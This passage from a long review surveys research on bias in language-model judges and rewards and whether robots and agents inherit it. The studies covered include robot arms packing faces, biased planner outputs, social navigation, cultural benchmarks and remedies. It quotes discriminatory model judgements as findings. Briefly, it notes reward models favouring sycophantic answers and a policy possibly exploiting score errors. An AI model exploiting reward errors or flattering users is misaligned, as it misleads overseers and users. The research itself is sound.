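In the second experiment, the agent could take a route where it had to kill a person or one where it had to break ten vases. GPT-3.5 had scored the killing at −10 and each broken vase at −3, so the vases added up to −30 and the reward favoured killing. This was partly because the scale stopped at −10. Wang then had GPT-3.5 compare whole routes, and raised the value of every action on the one it preferred. GPT-3.5 preferred the route with the vases, and by the end of training the agent killed no one in ten test runs. The same model's judgements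 favoured opposite behaviour depending on how the question was asked, much as language models' answers to cultural surveys can change with the survey's format.

The third experiment concerned manners. The grid contained a shower, a hamburger and a change of clothes, and the prompt to GPT-3.5 described the agent as either in public or in private. With the private prompt, the agent learned to seek out all three. With the public prompt, it avoided the shower and the clothes but still sought out the hamburger. The grid stayed the same, so a social norm in the reward very probably caused the change in behaviour.

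Wang compared GPT-3.5's scores with those of 15 people. The scores broadly matched except on eating in public, where the people disagreed widely. GPT-3.5 had scored it as eating in a restaurant, while some of the people had pictured public transport. The agent's preference for the hamburger therefore came from one reading of an ambiguous phrase. The grids were very simple, and Wang fixed the consequences of every event in advance.

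### Training on three moral theories

More recent work applies model-written moral labels to text dilemmas, where the agent, in the formal sense, is a chatbot that chooses between two written options. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 choose an option in each of 680 dilemmas under each of three theories: utilitarianism, deontology (which emphasises duties) and virtue ethics (which emphasises character). In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. Claude chose to kill the soldier under utilitarianism and refused under the other two theories.

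An and Du then trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model for each theory, using 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. A copy earned 3 points for choosing the option that Claude had picked under the copy's theory and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words typical of the theory. On 50 new dilemmas, the utilitarian copy's score for following its theory rose from 0.21 to 0.96, and the deontological copy's from 0.21 to 0.66. The virtue copy started at 0.59 and didn't improve.

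These scores convert the model's agreement with the three theories into shares that add up to 1, so they are not success rates. The conversion must have magnified the differences, because otherwise no share could exceed 0.58. An and Du also report each copy's best score during training, which makes the results look better than they are. Still, the copies started from the same model and learned from the same dilemmas, so the large shifts are good evidence that moral labels from a language model can change how a policy chooses in cases it has not encountered.

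All three theories are Western, as An and Du point out. Neither their experiment nor the game and grid-world studies trained agents on moral judgements from different cultures and compared how the agents behaved. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting judgements separately by country or language, which is part of what this comparison would need. Two versions of GALAD could then each learn from a different country's judgements, and people from both countries could label what each version does.

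## Tests of robots and other acting systems

Experiments on robots provide the most direct evidence that a biased model can affect physical actions. In most of them, the model runs while the robot works, either to perceive, by matching objects to words, or to plan, by choosing the next action. Its bias then lasts only as long as the developer keeps using that model. When a model is used to reward a robot during training, any bias it passes on stays in the robot's policy even after the developer switches the model off.

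### Faces on blocks

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested a published system for controlling a robot arm. Its policy takes an overhead picture of a table and a command such as "pack the blue ball in the brown box", and outputs where to pick something up and where to put it down. The policy learned by imitating demonstrations, without a reward. For perception, it uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with sentences, as a fixed component that helps it find the object named in the command.

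The researchers put two blocks in front of a simulated robot arm, each covered with copies of a photograph of a face. The 597 photographs came from a research database in which people had recorded their own sex and race or ethnicity. The robot received one of 62 commands, such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box", and could take up to three actions. A face doesn't show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so there was no good reason to choose one block over the other.

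Across 1.3 million trials, the robot packed men's faces about 50% of the time and women's about 40%. Of the 28 comparisons between groups, 27 were statistically significant, but with so many trials even a tiny gap would be significant, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative. The largest gap, nearly 12 percentage points, was between Black women and Asian men.

To look for specific stereotypes, the researchers compared each label with the neutral command "pack the person block in the brown box". The robot chose Black men about 10% more often with "criminal" and Latino men about 10% more often with "janitor". It chose women of every group less often with "doctor", and Black and Latina women more often with "homemaker". The researchers divided each group's rate by the rate for White men on the same command, so the result for "criminal" could mean that the robot packed more Black men, fewer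 White men, or both.

The words of a command reach the policy through CLIP, so CLIP very probably caused the differences between labels. The overall preference for men's faces is harder to attribute because the researchers didn't run a version of the policy without CLIP, and another part of the system might respond more strongly to some photographs than to others.

In a third of the trials, the robot packed neither block. Hundt and colleagues count this as the right response to such commands and point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would score 100%. They expect robots that learn by reinforcement to repeat and amplify these disparities, but they didn't train one.

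### Trust, distance and chores

A later study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), tested language models as planners. Its method comes from SayCan, a system that uses a language model to choose a robot's actions. The model receives the beginning of a sentence and a list of possible endings, and the robot would carry out the most probable one. For example, one sentence describes how far the robot will stand from "a German person", with the endings "close", "moderate" and "far". The researchers tried dozens of descriptions of people with GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both now long outdated, and did not use an actual robot.

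GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind, paralysed, "mute" and "Gypsy" people as factory partners. It also predicted dirty offices for "Gypsy" people, with a probability of at least 0.8, but not for "Romani" people, although the two words refer to the same group. An audit using only one of these words could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Mistral rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as a high security risk with a probability of at least 0.7. When asked what distance people would prefer, GPT-3.5 chose "far" only for autistic people, while Mistral chose it for Jewish people and atheists.

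The bias did not always run against disadvantaged groups. As a rescue robot, GPT-3.5 gave low priority to people described as White or able-bodied.

Some of the choices were also very close. Mistral gave "low" trust a probability of about 0.35 for almost everyone, close to the 0.33 that each of three equally likely options would get. But "low" had the highest probability for Black people and several other groups, so a robot that always takes the most probable option would assign them low trust every time.

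The models also chose which of two people to assist or ask for help, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders in which the people were mentioned. The table shows differences in probability. A positive number means the model tended to choose the man or the non-disabled person.

| Task | GPT-3.5: man or woman | GPT-3.5: non-disabled or disabled | Mistral: man or woman | Mistral: non-disabled or disabled |
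|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a heavy box | 0.32 | 0.98 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| Cook dinner | −0.11 | 0.67 | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| Do the laundry | −0.42 | 0.66 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| Serve coffee | 0.14 | 0.27 | −0.07 | −0.48 |
| Take notes | −0.14 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| Receive help with luggage | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.14 | −0.28 |

GPT-3.5 tended to prefer men for the heavy box and women for the laundry, in line with traditional gender roles. According to the text of the paper, it also preferred women for serving coffee, but the paper's table shows the opposite. GPT-3.5 nearly always preferred a non-disabled person for cooking, even when the other person's disability would not affect cooking. Its preference for helping disabled hotel guests with their luggage is easier to defend, since some of them may need the help more.

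Mistral leaned towards women and disabled people for every task in the table, including carrying boxes, taking notes and receiving help. This pattern doesn't fit any obvious stereotype about work, and may have more to do with how Mistral processes the words in the options.

### Descriptions of care robots

*Encoding Inequity* (Korpan, 2025) looks at an earlier stage, in which a language model describes what a robot should be like. Korpan asked ChatGPT 4o, in the role of a caregiving robot for a particular kind of person, to describe its characteristics, its responsibilities and a typical scenario. Korpan repeated this with 138 labels for the person, such as "Bangladeshi person" and "person with dementia", and once with no label.

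The descriptions averaged between 715 and 750 words in each category. Those for disability were less positive, with an average sentiment score of 0.125, compared with 0.153 for age and for race, ethnicity and nationality. Sentences averaged about 17 words for age and disability and nearly 19 for the other categories. The description without a label was most similar to those for age groups and least similar to those for races, ethnicities and nationalities. ChatGPT's default person in need of care therefore seems to be defined more by age than by origin.

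These measurements are weak evidence about the quality of care. A text about helping someone after an amputation will probably contain more negative words than one about helping a healthy adult, even if both robots are equally kind. Shorter sentences may be easier to follow, and a good care robot should do different things for a person with dementia than for a teenager. To find unfair differences, a researcher would need to compare people with the same needs, such as two wheelchair users of different ethnicities, and check which services each description includes.

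### What would turn these into tests of inheritance

None of these studies used a model's judgement as a reward. CLIP helped the arm interpret each command, GPT-3.5 and Mistral chose actions directly, and ChatGPT wrote text that no robot learned from. The studies show that models can be biased about people in ways that matter for robots, which is the first step in showing that bias passes to agents through rewards. The arm's actions were also biased, but not because of a reward.

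With a few changes, Hundt and colleagues' experiment could test whether a robot inherits bias from the model that rewards it. The experimenter would remove CLIP from the policy and use it only during training, to reward one robot arm for packing faces that match "a doctor". A second arm would learn from the same scores with each group's average subtracted, so that no group received higher rewards on average. The experimenter would then show both arms new faces. If only the first arm favoured men, the bias would have passed through the reward.

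The probabilities in the second study could likewise become rewards for a robot that learns where to stand. ChatGPT's lists of responsibilities could serve as goals, as Codex's suggestions did in the survival game. If the list for a disabled person left out visiting friends, a robot that learned only from those goals would not be rewarded for offering it.

A biased reward can produce unequal treatment only if the policy can tell the groups apart. Suppose the household robot gets a higher reward for handing the dishcloth to the mother, but it observes only the positions of two people. It can't learn to favour the mother directly, but if she usually stands nearer the sink during training, it may learn to serve whoever stands there. A test of such a robot should therefore also vary features that correlate with the group, such as position, height or clothing.

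### A warning about inherited bias

In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the model does provide the reward. A simulated robot practises a task while the system collects pictures of what happens. A vision-language model receives two of these pictures and a one-sentence goal. It describes how well each picture meets the goal, then names the better one or reports no difference. The system discards the undecided pairs and trains a reward model on the rest, using the same formula as for NetHack. As the robot improves, the system collects new pictures, updates the reward model and rescores the robot's earlier experience.

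The researchers tested this on seven tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and moving a glass of water without spilling it. On all seven, the robots did better than robots trained on CLIP scores. On six, they did at least as well as robots trained on preferences derived from the benchmark's own reward. They did better than this second group at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the hand-written reward also gave credit for grasping the cube, which wasn't necessary. Here the model's judgement may have avoided a mistake that people made in writing the reward.

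The paper's impact statement warns that a bias in the vision-language model might pass to the reward and then to the learned policy, and advises developers to examine the policy's behaviour before using the policy where safety matters. The experiments don't test this warning, and their tasks involve no people who could be treated unequally.

The model's labels were less reliable when the two pictures were similar than when one showed much more progress. If a test asks which of two equally thirsty guests gets the water, the right answer is that there is no difference, and the system would discard the pair. But a model with a slight preference for one guest would supply a label, and the reward model would learn from it.

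The reward model processed pictures, while the policy received data about the simulation's state, such as where objects were. In a test with two guests, the policy could learn to favour one group only if those data included the guests' identities or something correlated with their group. Giving the policy camera images would make unequal treatment easier to learn.

Wang and colleagues' water task could be adapted to test the warning. The robot would carry the glass to either of two guests, with their places at the table and all other details balanced. One group of robots would learn from the model's ordinary labels. The other would learn only from labels that stayed the same for the same level of progress when the researchers swapped the guests and showed the model each pair again. A difference in whom the two groups serve would be good evidence that robots inherit the model's bias. The experiments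 on video generators suggest that this could happen, although generators don't act in a world.

### Polite paths and personal space

A robot that moves among people has to decide how closely to pass them, and developers increasingly use vision-language models for this. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, survey the field. One of the systems they cover, VLM-Social-Nav, asks a model for the most considerate way to move and turns the answer into a cost. An ordinary planner then chooses the movement with the lowest total, roughly

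total cost = goal cost + obstacle cost + w × social cost

where w is the weight of the model's advice. Suppose a direct path has a goal cost of 4 and a detour has a goal cost of 5, while obstacles cost nothing on either. The detour has no social cost, and w is 2. If the model gives the direct path a social cost of 0.3 when it leads past one group of people, the total is 4.6 and the robot goes straight. If the model gives the same path a social cost of 0.8 when it leads past another group, the total is 5.6 and the robot takes the detour. A difference in the model's judgement changes the robot's route only when it outweighs the other costs.

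The model scores movements while the robot is working. This is close to a reward, but the robot doesn't learn from the scores, so the effect disappears without the model. The survey also mentions SocialNav-MoE, a navigation model trained partly by reinforcement learning with a reward for similarity of meaning. Here a score can change what the model learns.

Personal space is a natural test of cultural bias because no single distance is correct for everyone. Cai and colleagues' navigation survey reports that personal space, polite behaviour and preferences about passing depend on context and culture. A robot that people in one city find considerate might therefore seem pushy or oddly distant in another. The survey calls for evaluations that account for these differences.

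*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a cultural default could enter a robot's choices. A four-legged robot generates several safe paths and draws them on its camera image, and a small vision-language model chooses one. The paper describes this model as a proxy for the average human. The model learned from 4,851 choices by GPT-4o, which was prompted to apply common conventions that most people follow. It is a planner trained by imitation, not by reward, but it could still retain GPT-4o's defaults about good manners after GPT-4o was no longer in use.

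The pictures for this training came from SCAND, a collection of robot recordings from a single city, according to the survey. GPT-4o's defaults and that city's customs could both affect the result. Averaging people's preferences can also produce a result that suits nobody. If half the people in a building like a robot to stay 0.6 metres away and the other half prefer 1.2 metres, the average of 0.9 metres is needlessly far for the first group and too close for the second.

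Fang and colleagues tested the robot in four staged scenes, three times each. People talked while walking, took photographs, queued at a vending machine or cleaned a glass wall from a ladder. The robot never entered the areas the researchers had marked as socially off limits, such as the space between a photographer and the person posing. VLM-Social-Nav failed to reach its goal within 90 seconds in two of the scenes.

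This is good evidence that the robot can avoid obvious rudeness. But the researchers counted a violation of personal space only when the robot came within 0.25 metres of someone. A robot that always passed at 0.4 metres would get a perfect score on this measure, even among people who found that uncomfortable. The experiments didn't compare people from different cultures.

A system for a café robot relied more explicitly on cultural knowledge. For *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) drove a wheeled rubbish bin around a university café by remote control for five days. They recorded 106 approaches to people and later used the recordings to test a system that decides whether the robot should approach, leave or wait. When simple detectors pick up a glance at the robot, or the robot comes within 1.2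 metres of someone, a vision-language model interprets a two-second video clip. The detectors reduced the number of clips the model had to process from 487 to 129.

Here the model interpreted people's behaviour and chose the robot's next move, and no policy learned from its answers. The researchers value these models partly for the "broad cultural priors" in their training data, and also note that the same gesture can mean different things in different cultures. They treat looking away as a possible sign that a person doesn't want service. Where people avoid eye contact out of politeness, the robot might leave customers who wanted to use it. All the recordings came from one café, so they can't show how often this would happen.

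Adjusting a robot's behavior to culture can itself create stereotypes. A robot that keeps the same distance from everyone may follow one society's default. If a developer tried to correct this by having the robot guess each person's nationality or religion and look up a suitable distance, the robot would treat people differently because of a guess about their identity. The large distance Mistral set from Jewish people shows how this could go wrong. An evaluation should therefore check separately whether people in different places find the robot's distance comfortable and whether the robot treats people in the same place differently when they behave the same way.

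As with GALAD, researchers could test whether robots inherit biases by training a separate group of robots on each country's preferences. They would then switch off the scoring model and measure how much distance each robot keeps when passing people in identical scenes.

### Grading agents by what they leave behind

Robot trials with people from several countries are expensive, and software agents are easier to compare. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,600 office tasks for language-model agents, covering seven languages and eight cultural settings. An agent might have to find receipts in a user's emails, fill in an expenses form and send it to a manager. The researchers wrote the tasks for each setting instead of translating them from English, and people who knew the language and culture checked them.

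The benchmark grades the agent's actions rather than its statements about a culture. After the agent finishes, a program checks the resulting files, for example to see whether a spreadsheet cell contains the right number or whether two appointments overlap. The agent succeeds only if every check passes and all unrelated files are unchanged. Each task includes about 20 distracting items, such as old versions of the document the agent needs.

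The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 59.3% of the tasks, but only 49.2% without altering anything else. The table shows the stricter measure for the three best agents in four of the settings.

| Agent | US English | Spanish | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 49.9% | 46.2% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.4% | 48.9% | 47.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 56.0% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 43.5% |

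Ranaldi and colleagues caution that these gaps may reflect language skills, local document formats or harder tasks, so they aren't a direct measure of cultural bias. Comparing agents partly avoids this problem because they all attempted the same tasks. Gemini scored 19.8 points lower in Chinese than in US English, and GPT-5 scored 18.6 points lower, but the Chinese model Qwen scored only 12.5 points lower. Harder tasks alone don't easily explain Qwen's smaller drop, but its better command of Chinese might, even if the agents don't differ in cultural knowledge. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

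WorldBench doesn't train agents on rewards, but researchers could use this kind of grading to look for inheritance. They would train two copies of an agent on rewards from judges with different cultural defaults, then compare the files each copy leaves. The current tasks specify the user's location, so researchers would have to remove it from some of them to reveal a default. For example, if an email proposes a meeting on 03/04, the calendar would show whether the agent chose 4 March, as most Americans would, or 3 April, as most Britons would.

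Most of the checks are simple comparisons, so a biased judge can't affect them. Emails and notes are an exception, because a language model decides whether they meet the requirements. A study of inheritance would need a separate grader for these.

Final states also don't show how the agent reached them. If the household robot hands out four plates, everyone ends up with one, even if it always serves the father first. To detect this, researchers would have to record the order of its actions as well as the result. The same applies to a navigation robot that reaches its destination but cuts in front of one group of people more often than another.

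### Tracing an incident to a reward

None of these robot studies reports an incident outside the laboratory that investigators traced to a biased language-model reward. Hundt and colleagues mention harm from robots in public places, including wheelchair users trapped on a sidewalk. They also mention a database that listed more than 100 AI incidents by 2021. Such cases show that a robot's failures can harm some groups more than others, but the paper doesn't attribute them to a language-model reward.

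Suppose a delivery robot repeatedly cuts in front of people in wheelchairs. Finding the cause would be difficult even with full access to the robot. Its cameras may fail to detect wheelchair users, its planner may predict their movements badly, or a judge may have rewarded it in training for passing them too closely. The robot's records would show what its cameras detected and which path it took, but not the judge's scores, because the judge ran only during training.

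Investigators would need the original judge, its prompt and the training settings. They could then have the judge score the same recorded path twice, once with the wheelchair user and once with a person walking at the same speed. If the scores differed, the investigators would still have to retrain the robot with that difference removed to see whether it stopped cutting in. They could run neither test if the developer had kept only the finished policy.

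## Remedies that have been tried

Tracing a finished robot's bias back to its reward is difficult, so developers apply most remedies while they are still building the reward. Some remedies change the preference data, and others the reward model, the judge or the objective. A few replace general norms with one user's wishes.

### Preference data from several cultures

A reward can reflect local customs only if someone who knows them has compared the answers. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and had native speakers rate the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural fit. They then paired the best and worst answers to each question and tuned four chatbots on the pairs. Their main method, direct preference optimisation, makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. *CARE* therefore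 tests the effect of better human preference data rather than of a better language-model reward.

GPT-4o rated the chatbots' answers against human reference answers, and its ratings correlated strongly with native speakers' ratings (0.93). The table shows the average ratings before and after tuning.

| Chatbot | Chinese culture | Arab culture | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.5 → 6.9 | 5.3 → 5.8 | 5.1 → 5.3 |
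| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3 → 7.6 | 4.6 → 5.1 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 → 4.9 | 3.3 → 3.9 | 2.6 → 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 → 3.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 | 2.3 → 2.3 |

General preference data usually helped less, even when there was more of it. Guo and colleagues conclude that models with little cultural knowledge hardly benefit from tuning. Mistral's results fit this, but Llama scored almost as low on Chinese culture before tuning and gained more than any other model.

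The Japanese results give better evidence that preferences can't replace knowledge. Tuning Llama on CARE raised its rating from 2.6 to 3.1. A version with further training on Japanese text scored 5.7 before tuning on CARE and 6.0 after. The exponential formula suggests why, since even a good reward may not make the right answer common if the model almost never produces it. Christian and colleagues' experiments showed that more preference data can shrink a base model's lean towards certain values, which is a different problem from missing knowledge.

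CARE's main ratings also came from only nine people: two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers. Additional raters largely agreed with them on a sample, but nine people can't represent the range of opinion in these societies.

Even a large group of raters can't choose an answer they aren't shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about answers to everyday chatbot questions. For example, a reply to a grieving person might appeal to faith or offer secular comfort. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional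 answer only 15% of the time.

As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values. This raised the figure for traditional answers to 60%. They then tuned Llama chatbots to favour one set of values at a time. The tuned chatbots beat the originals about as often as chance would predict with ordinary candidate answers, and about 70–90% of the time with varied ones. One tuning method was reinforcement learning with rewards from a GPT-4o judge. However, the same judge labelled the training data and decided the winners, so the results show that the chatbots learned to give answers that the judge classes as traditional, which may not be what traditional users want.

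Zhang, Milli and colleagues also used varied candidates to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The tuning experiments used older prompts and the judge's choices instead of these comparisons, so they don't measure how much the new dataset would help.

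### Editing the reward model's internal activity

New judgements are expensive, and a developer may only want to remove one known fault from a reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this without retraining the model. Just before a reward model scores a text, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. To find the part of h that reflects wordiness, the researchers average h over long correct answers and over short ones, then subtract the second average from the first. They scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p, and remove the part of h that lies along it:

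h′ = h − (p · h)p

Reward models usually calculate the score as a weighted sum of these numbers, r = w · h. The corrected score is then

r′ = r − (p · h)(w · p)

The subtracted term is the reward that the text gained or lost through that direction. The researchers call the method mechanistic reward shaping. Unlike potential-based reward shaping, it is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

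The correction was tested on five reward models. The oldest favoured long answers, and the correction cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on a general benchmark. Some newer models favoured short answers instead, probably because their developers had tried to stop them from rewarding length. These models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one, and the correction reduced this too. A similar edit reduced the penalty for answers that express uncertainty. Another reduced a preference for options in certain positions, but the effect was clear in only three models.

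None of the edits lowered average accuracy on the benchmark by more than about one percentage point. But the same edit can help one model and harm another. One test measured the correlation between how much a reward model favoured confident wording and whether the answer was correct. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

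The method did not work well for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24–63% of cases, although they had all ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards varied with how closely a text's style resembled that of particular language models. They think this bias is too entangled with content for such a simple correction.

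They suggest that fairness may be equally complex, but they didn't test stereotypes. Removing a direction for gender could stop a reward model from favouring the mother when the household robot hands out a dishcloth. But it could also make the model worse at rewarding the robot for giving the cloth to the father when he asked for it.

The researchers didn't train a policy on the corrected rewards. In the test closest to that, reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, and the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

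### Writing cultural criteria before judging

Zhang and colleagues found in their cultural benchmark study that many reward models react more to surface features, such as a country's name, than to the custom an answer describes. Their remedy, Think-as-Locals, has a language model write criteria suited to the culture before it chooses between two answers.

Reinforcement learning trains the model to do this well. The model earns 1 point for choosing the answer preferred in the training data and loses 1 for choosing the other. It also earns more if its criteria make the correct verdict more likely.

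On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of the benchmark, this training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62.6% to 78.8%. A 32-billion-parameter version rose from 71.4% to 84.3%, ahead of Qwen3-235B at 76.0%. After training, changes to the custom affected the model's judgements more, and surface changes affected them less.

Much of the improvement probably came from the training data, which included CARE. When the researchers trained a competing method on comparable data, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, only 3.3 points behind Think-as-Locals at the same model size. Think-as-Locals also can't correct a biased label, because if the wrong answer is labeled as better, the model gets a higher reward for writing criteria that support it.

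Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots in the same study, but with other reward models. Think-as-Locals therefore scores well on reward benchmarks, but no one has yet tested whether training a chatbot with it makes the chatbot more culturally aware.

### Combining judges

In *Judging the Judges*, averaging two judges' scores, which might dilute the bias of either one, didn't beat using the better judge alone. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to answer medical questions, using judges' rubric scores as the reward. The model scored 0.296 on a medical test when Gemini was the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek and 0.307 with the average of the two.

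The researchers' alternative, RaRE, gives more weight to a judge that is confident in its rating. It also adjusts rewards when judges disagree. In the medical experiment, if two judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale, RaRE replaced that answer's reward with the average reward for the other answers to the same question, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged the disputed answer.

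The RaRE model reached 0.364 with DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini as judges, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. It also came first when a judge from a different model family graded the answers. On a science test, the improvement from 0.406 to 0.412 was not statistically significant.

Suppose two equally confident judges rate the household robot, and one of them is biased by a stereotype. The fair judge gives every handover a 5. The biased judge gives a 5 when the mother receives the cloth and a 3 when the father does. Simple averaging leaves a one-point gap between the parents. RaRE treats the father's handovers as disputed and gives them the average score of the other handovers, which is 5, so the gap disappears. But if the biased judge gives the father a 4, the disagreement is too small to trigger the correction, and a half-point gap remains. If both judges give him a 3, they don't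 disagree, so RaRE doesn't correct the scores.

The researchers acknowledge that RaRE can't remove biases that all the judges share. Such biases may be common. In *Jury Duty*, for example, judges from American and Chinese developers differed little in which country's raters they matched. The RaRE researchers also warn that ignoring disputed answers could discard a correct safety warning that only one judge gives.

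### An objective with editable parts

Gaebler and colleagues replaced the single score of an ordinary reward model with a sum of named parts:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Each s is a language model's score for one criterion, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback, and each w is that criterion's weight. The researchers derived 329 criteria from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and used 89 in their experiments. They estimated the initial weights from preference labels, and a developer can then inspect and change them.

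In the job-recommendation experiment described earlier, this reward kept most of the added gender bias from reaching the chatbots. The relevant criterion measures whether a chatbot treats comparable people differently. A language model scores it by comparing the chatbot's answer with new answers to the same prompt with the person's demographic details changed. A chatbot that steers women towards nursing and men towards engineering would get the same score as one that does the reverse. The weight on this criterion can therefore discourage unequal treatment, but it can't favour the stereotype over its opposite. Some bias could still enter through another criterion that correlates with the stereotyped answer.

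When the researchers gave more weight to fulfilling requests, the chatbots became more helpful but also more harmful. The developer still can't directly control behaviour that the criteria don't cover. The model being trained also scored the criteria, so its own blind spots could affect the reward. With stronger training than the researchers used, the model might learn to exploit errors in the scores.

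### One household's preferences

For many household tasks, the right norm is whatever the people living there want. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built *TidyBot*, a tidying robot that starts from a few typed examples, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and dark purple shirts in the closet. GPT-3 summarises the examples as a rule, perhaps that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and the robot applies the rule to new objects.

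The researchers tested the rules on 96 simulated scenarios, each with four to ten examples.

| Information given to GPT-3 | New objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| No examples, only common sense | 45.6% |
| Examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| GPT-3's summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A person's summary of the examples | 97.5% |

The common-sense choices were usually reasonable, but often were not what the user wanted. Each scenario had two to five storage places, so guessing would have been right about 30% of the time. In tests with a real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of objects correctly.

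The user needs to give only two examples per storage place. However, the researchers created the preferences for the benchmark, and real households may be less consistent. Wu and colleagues also used the language model to choose where objects should go, not to train TidyBot with a reward, although a developer could turn the model's rules into one.

*LLM-Personalize* (Han, McInroe and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 as a policy to plan a robot's actions in Housekeep, the tidying simulator described earlier. For each simulated home, the planner first learned from demonstrations of 10 tasks. It then attempted 20 more, and the researchers trained it on the plans that had put objects in correct places.

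The success measure subtracts points when the robot moves an object from a correct place to a wrong one, so it can be negative. The table shows the results on new tasks in the same homes.

| Home | Before training | After demonstrations | After two rounds of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.6% | 17.6% | 29.6% |
| 2 | −9.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| 3 | −4.0% | 24.3% | 43.3% |
| 4 | −30.2% | 25.7% | 20.4% |

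These are large improvements, but some came from writing plans that the robot could carry out, not from learning where people wanted things. More importantly, the correct places came from Housekeep's answer key, which records the majority view of crowd workers, so the planner learned a general norm rather than the preferences of a particular household. To test personalisation, researchers would need to train two copies of the planner for households with different habits and check that each copy followed its own household's habits.

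The method would also require much more work from users than TidyBot does. Han and colleagues ran each of the 20 practice tasks five times per round and scored the results automatically against an answer key. A real household would have to supply the demonstrations and judge the placements itself, although it wouldn't need to judge the same placement twice.

### Language models as correctors of human bias

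Most of the remedies so far try to correct the language model. Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, argue that a language model can also correct human feedback, which they point out is often subjective and inconsistent. They propose having the model flag biased feedback before an agent learns from it.

The main example was a simulated car on a motorway. Computer rules replaced human feedback, with one set each for a balanced, an aggressive and a reckless driving style. The balanced rules added 2 points when the car had a safe path ahead and subtracted 1 for three lane changes. The aggressive rules subtracted 2 for the safe path and added 2 for the lane changes.

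Biased feedback reduced the agent's average reward by nearly 94%. Performance stayed close to its level with balanced feedback when a language model flagged the bias so that the system could correct the feedback, and also when the language model provided the feedback itself.

This is useful evidence that a language model can recognise bad driving advice, but the simulated bias doesn't resemble a social one. It favoured a driving style, not a group of people, and poor driving lowers the agent's score. A household robot rewarded for always assigning the laundry to women would still get the laundry done, so the language model would have to recognise the stereotype without any sign of failure. The language model may also have the same bias, as GPT-3.5 tended to choose women for the laundry in Azeem and colleagues' tests.

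Nazir and Banerjee acknowledge that language models have biases, but argue that these tend to be more systematic than human biases and so easier to audit. That could be an advantage before training, but during training consistent errors can do more harm than random ones.

A language model might be more useful for checking people's feedback if it had a narrower task. It could rewrite each scene with the mother and father swapped, and a program could flag any case where the person's reward changed. The model wouldn't need to judge which parent should do the laundry. Gaebler and colleagues compared altered prompts in a similar way, but Nazir and Banerjee didn't test this method.

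### Which remedies changed a trained policy

Some researchers tested their remedy by training a policy, while others tested only the reward or the choices of an untrained system.

| Remedy | Trained policy | How the researchers measured the result |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | Chatbots | GPT-4o's ratings of answers |
| Varied candidate answers | Chatbots | GPT-4o's comparison with the original chatbots |
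| Mechanistic reward shaping | None | Reward benchmarks and selection among finished answers |
| Think-as-Locals | None | Reward benchmarks |
| RaRE | Chatbot | Medical and science tests |
| Editable criteria | Chatbots | Job and film choices, and other tests of behaviour |
| TidyBot | None | Object placements in a benchmark and by a real robot |
| LLM-Personalize | Household planner | Object placements in simulated homes |
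| Correcting human feedback | Simulated agents, including a driver | Reward earned in the simulator |

Only the study of editable criteria measured a gender stereotype in trained policies. LLM-Personalize and the driving experiment trained agents that act in an environment, but neither tested whether the agents treated social groups differently. RaRE's results show that answers were better overall, but not that they were less biased.

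### Choosing whose norm to follow

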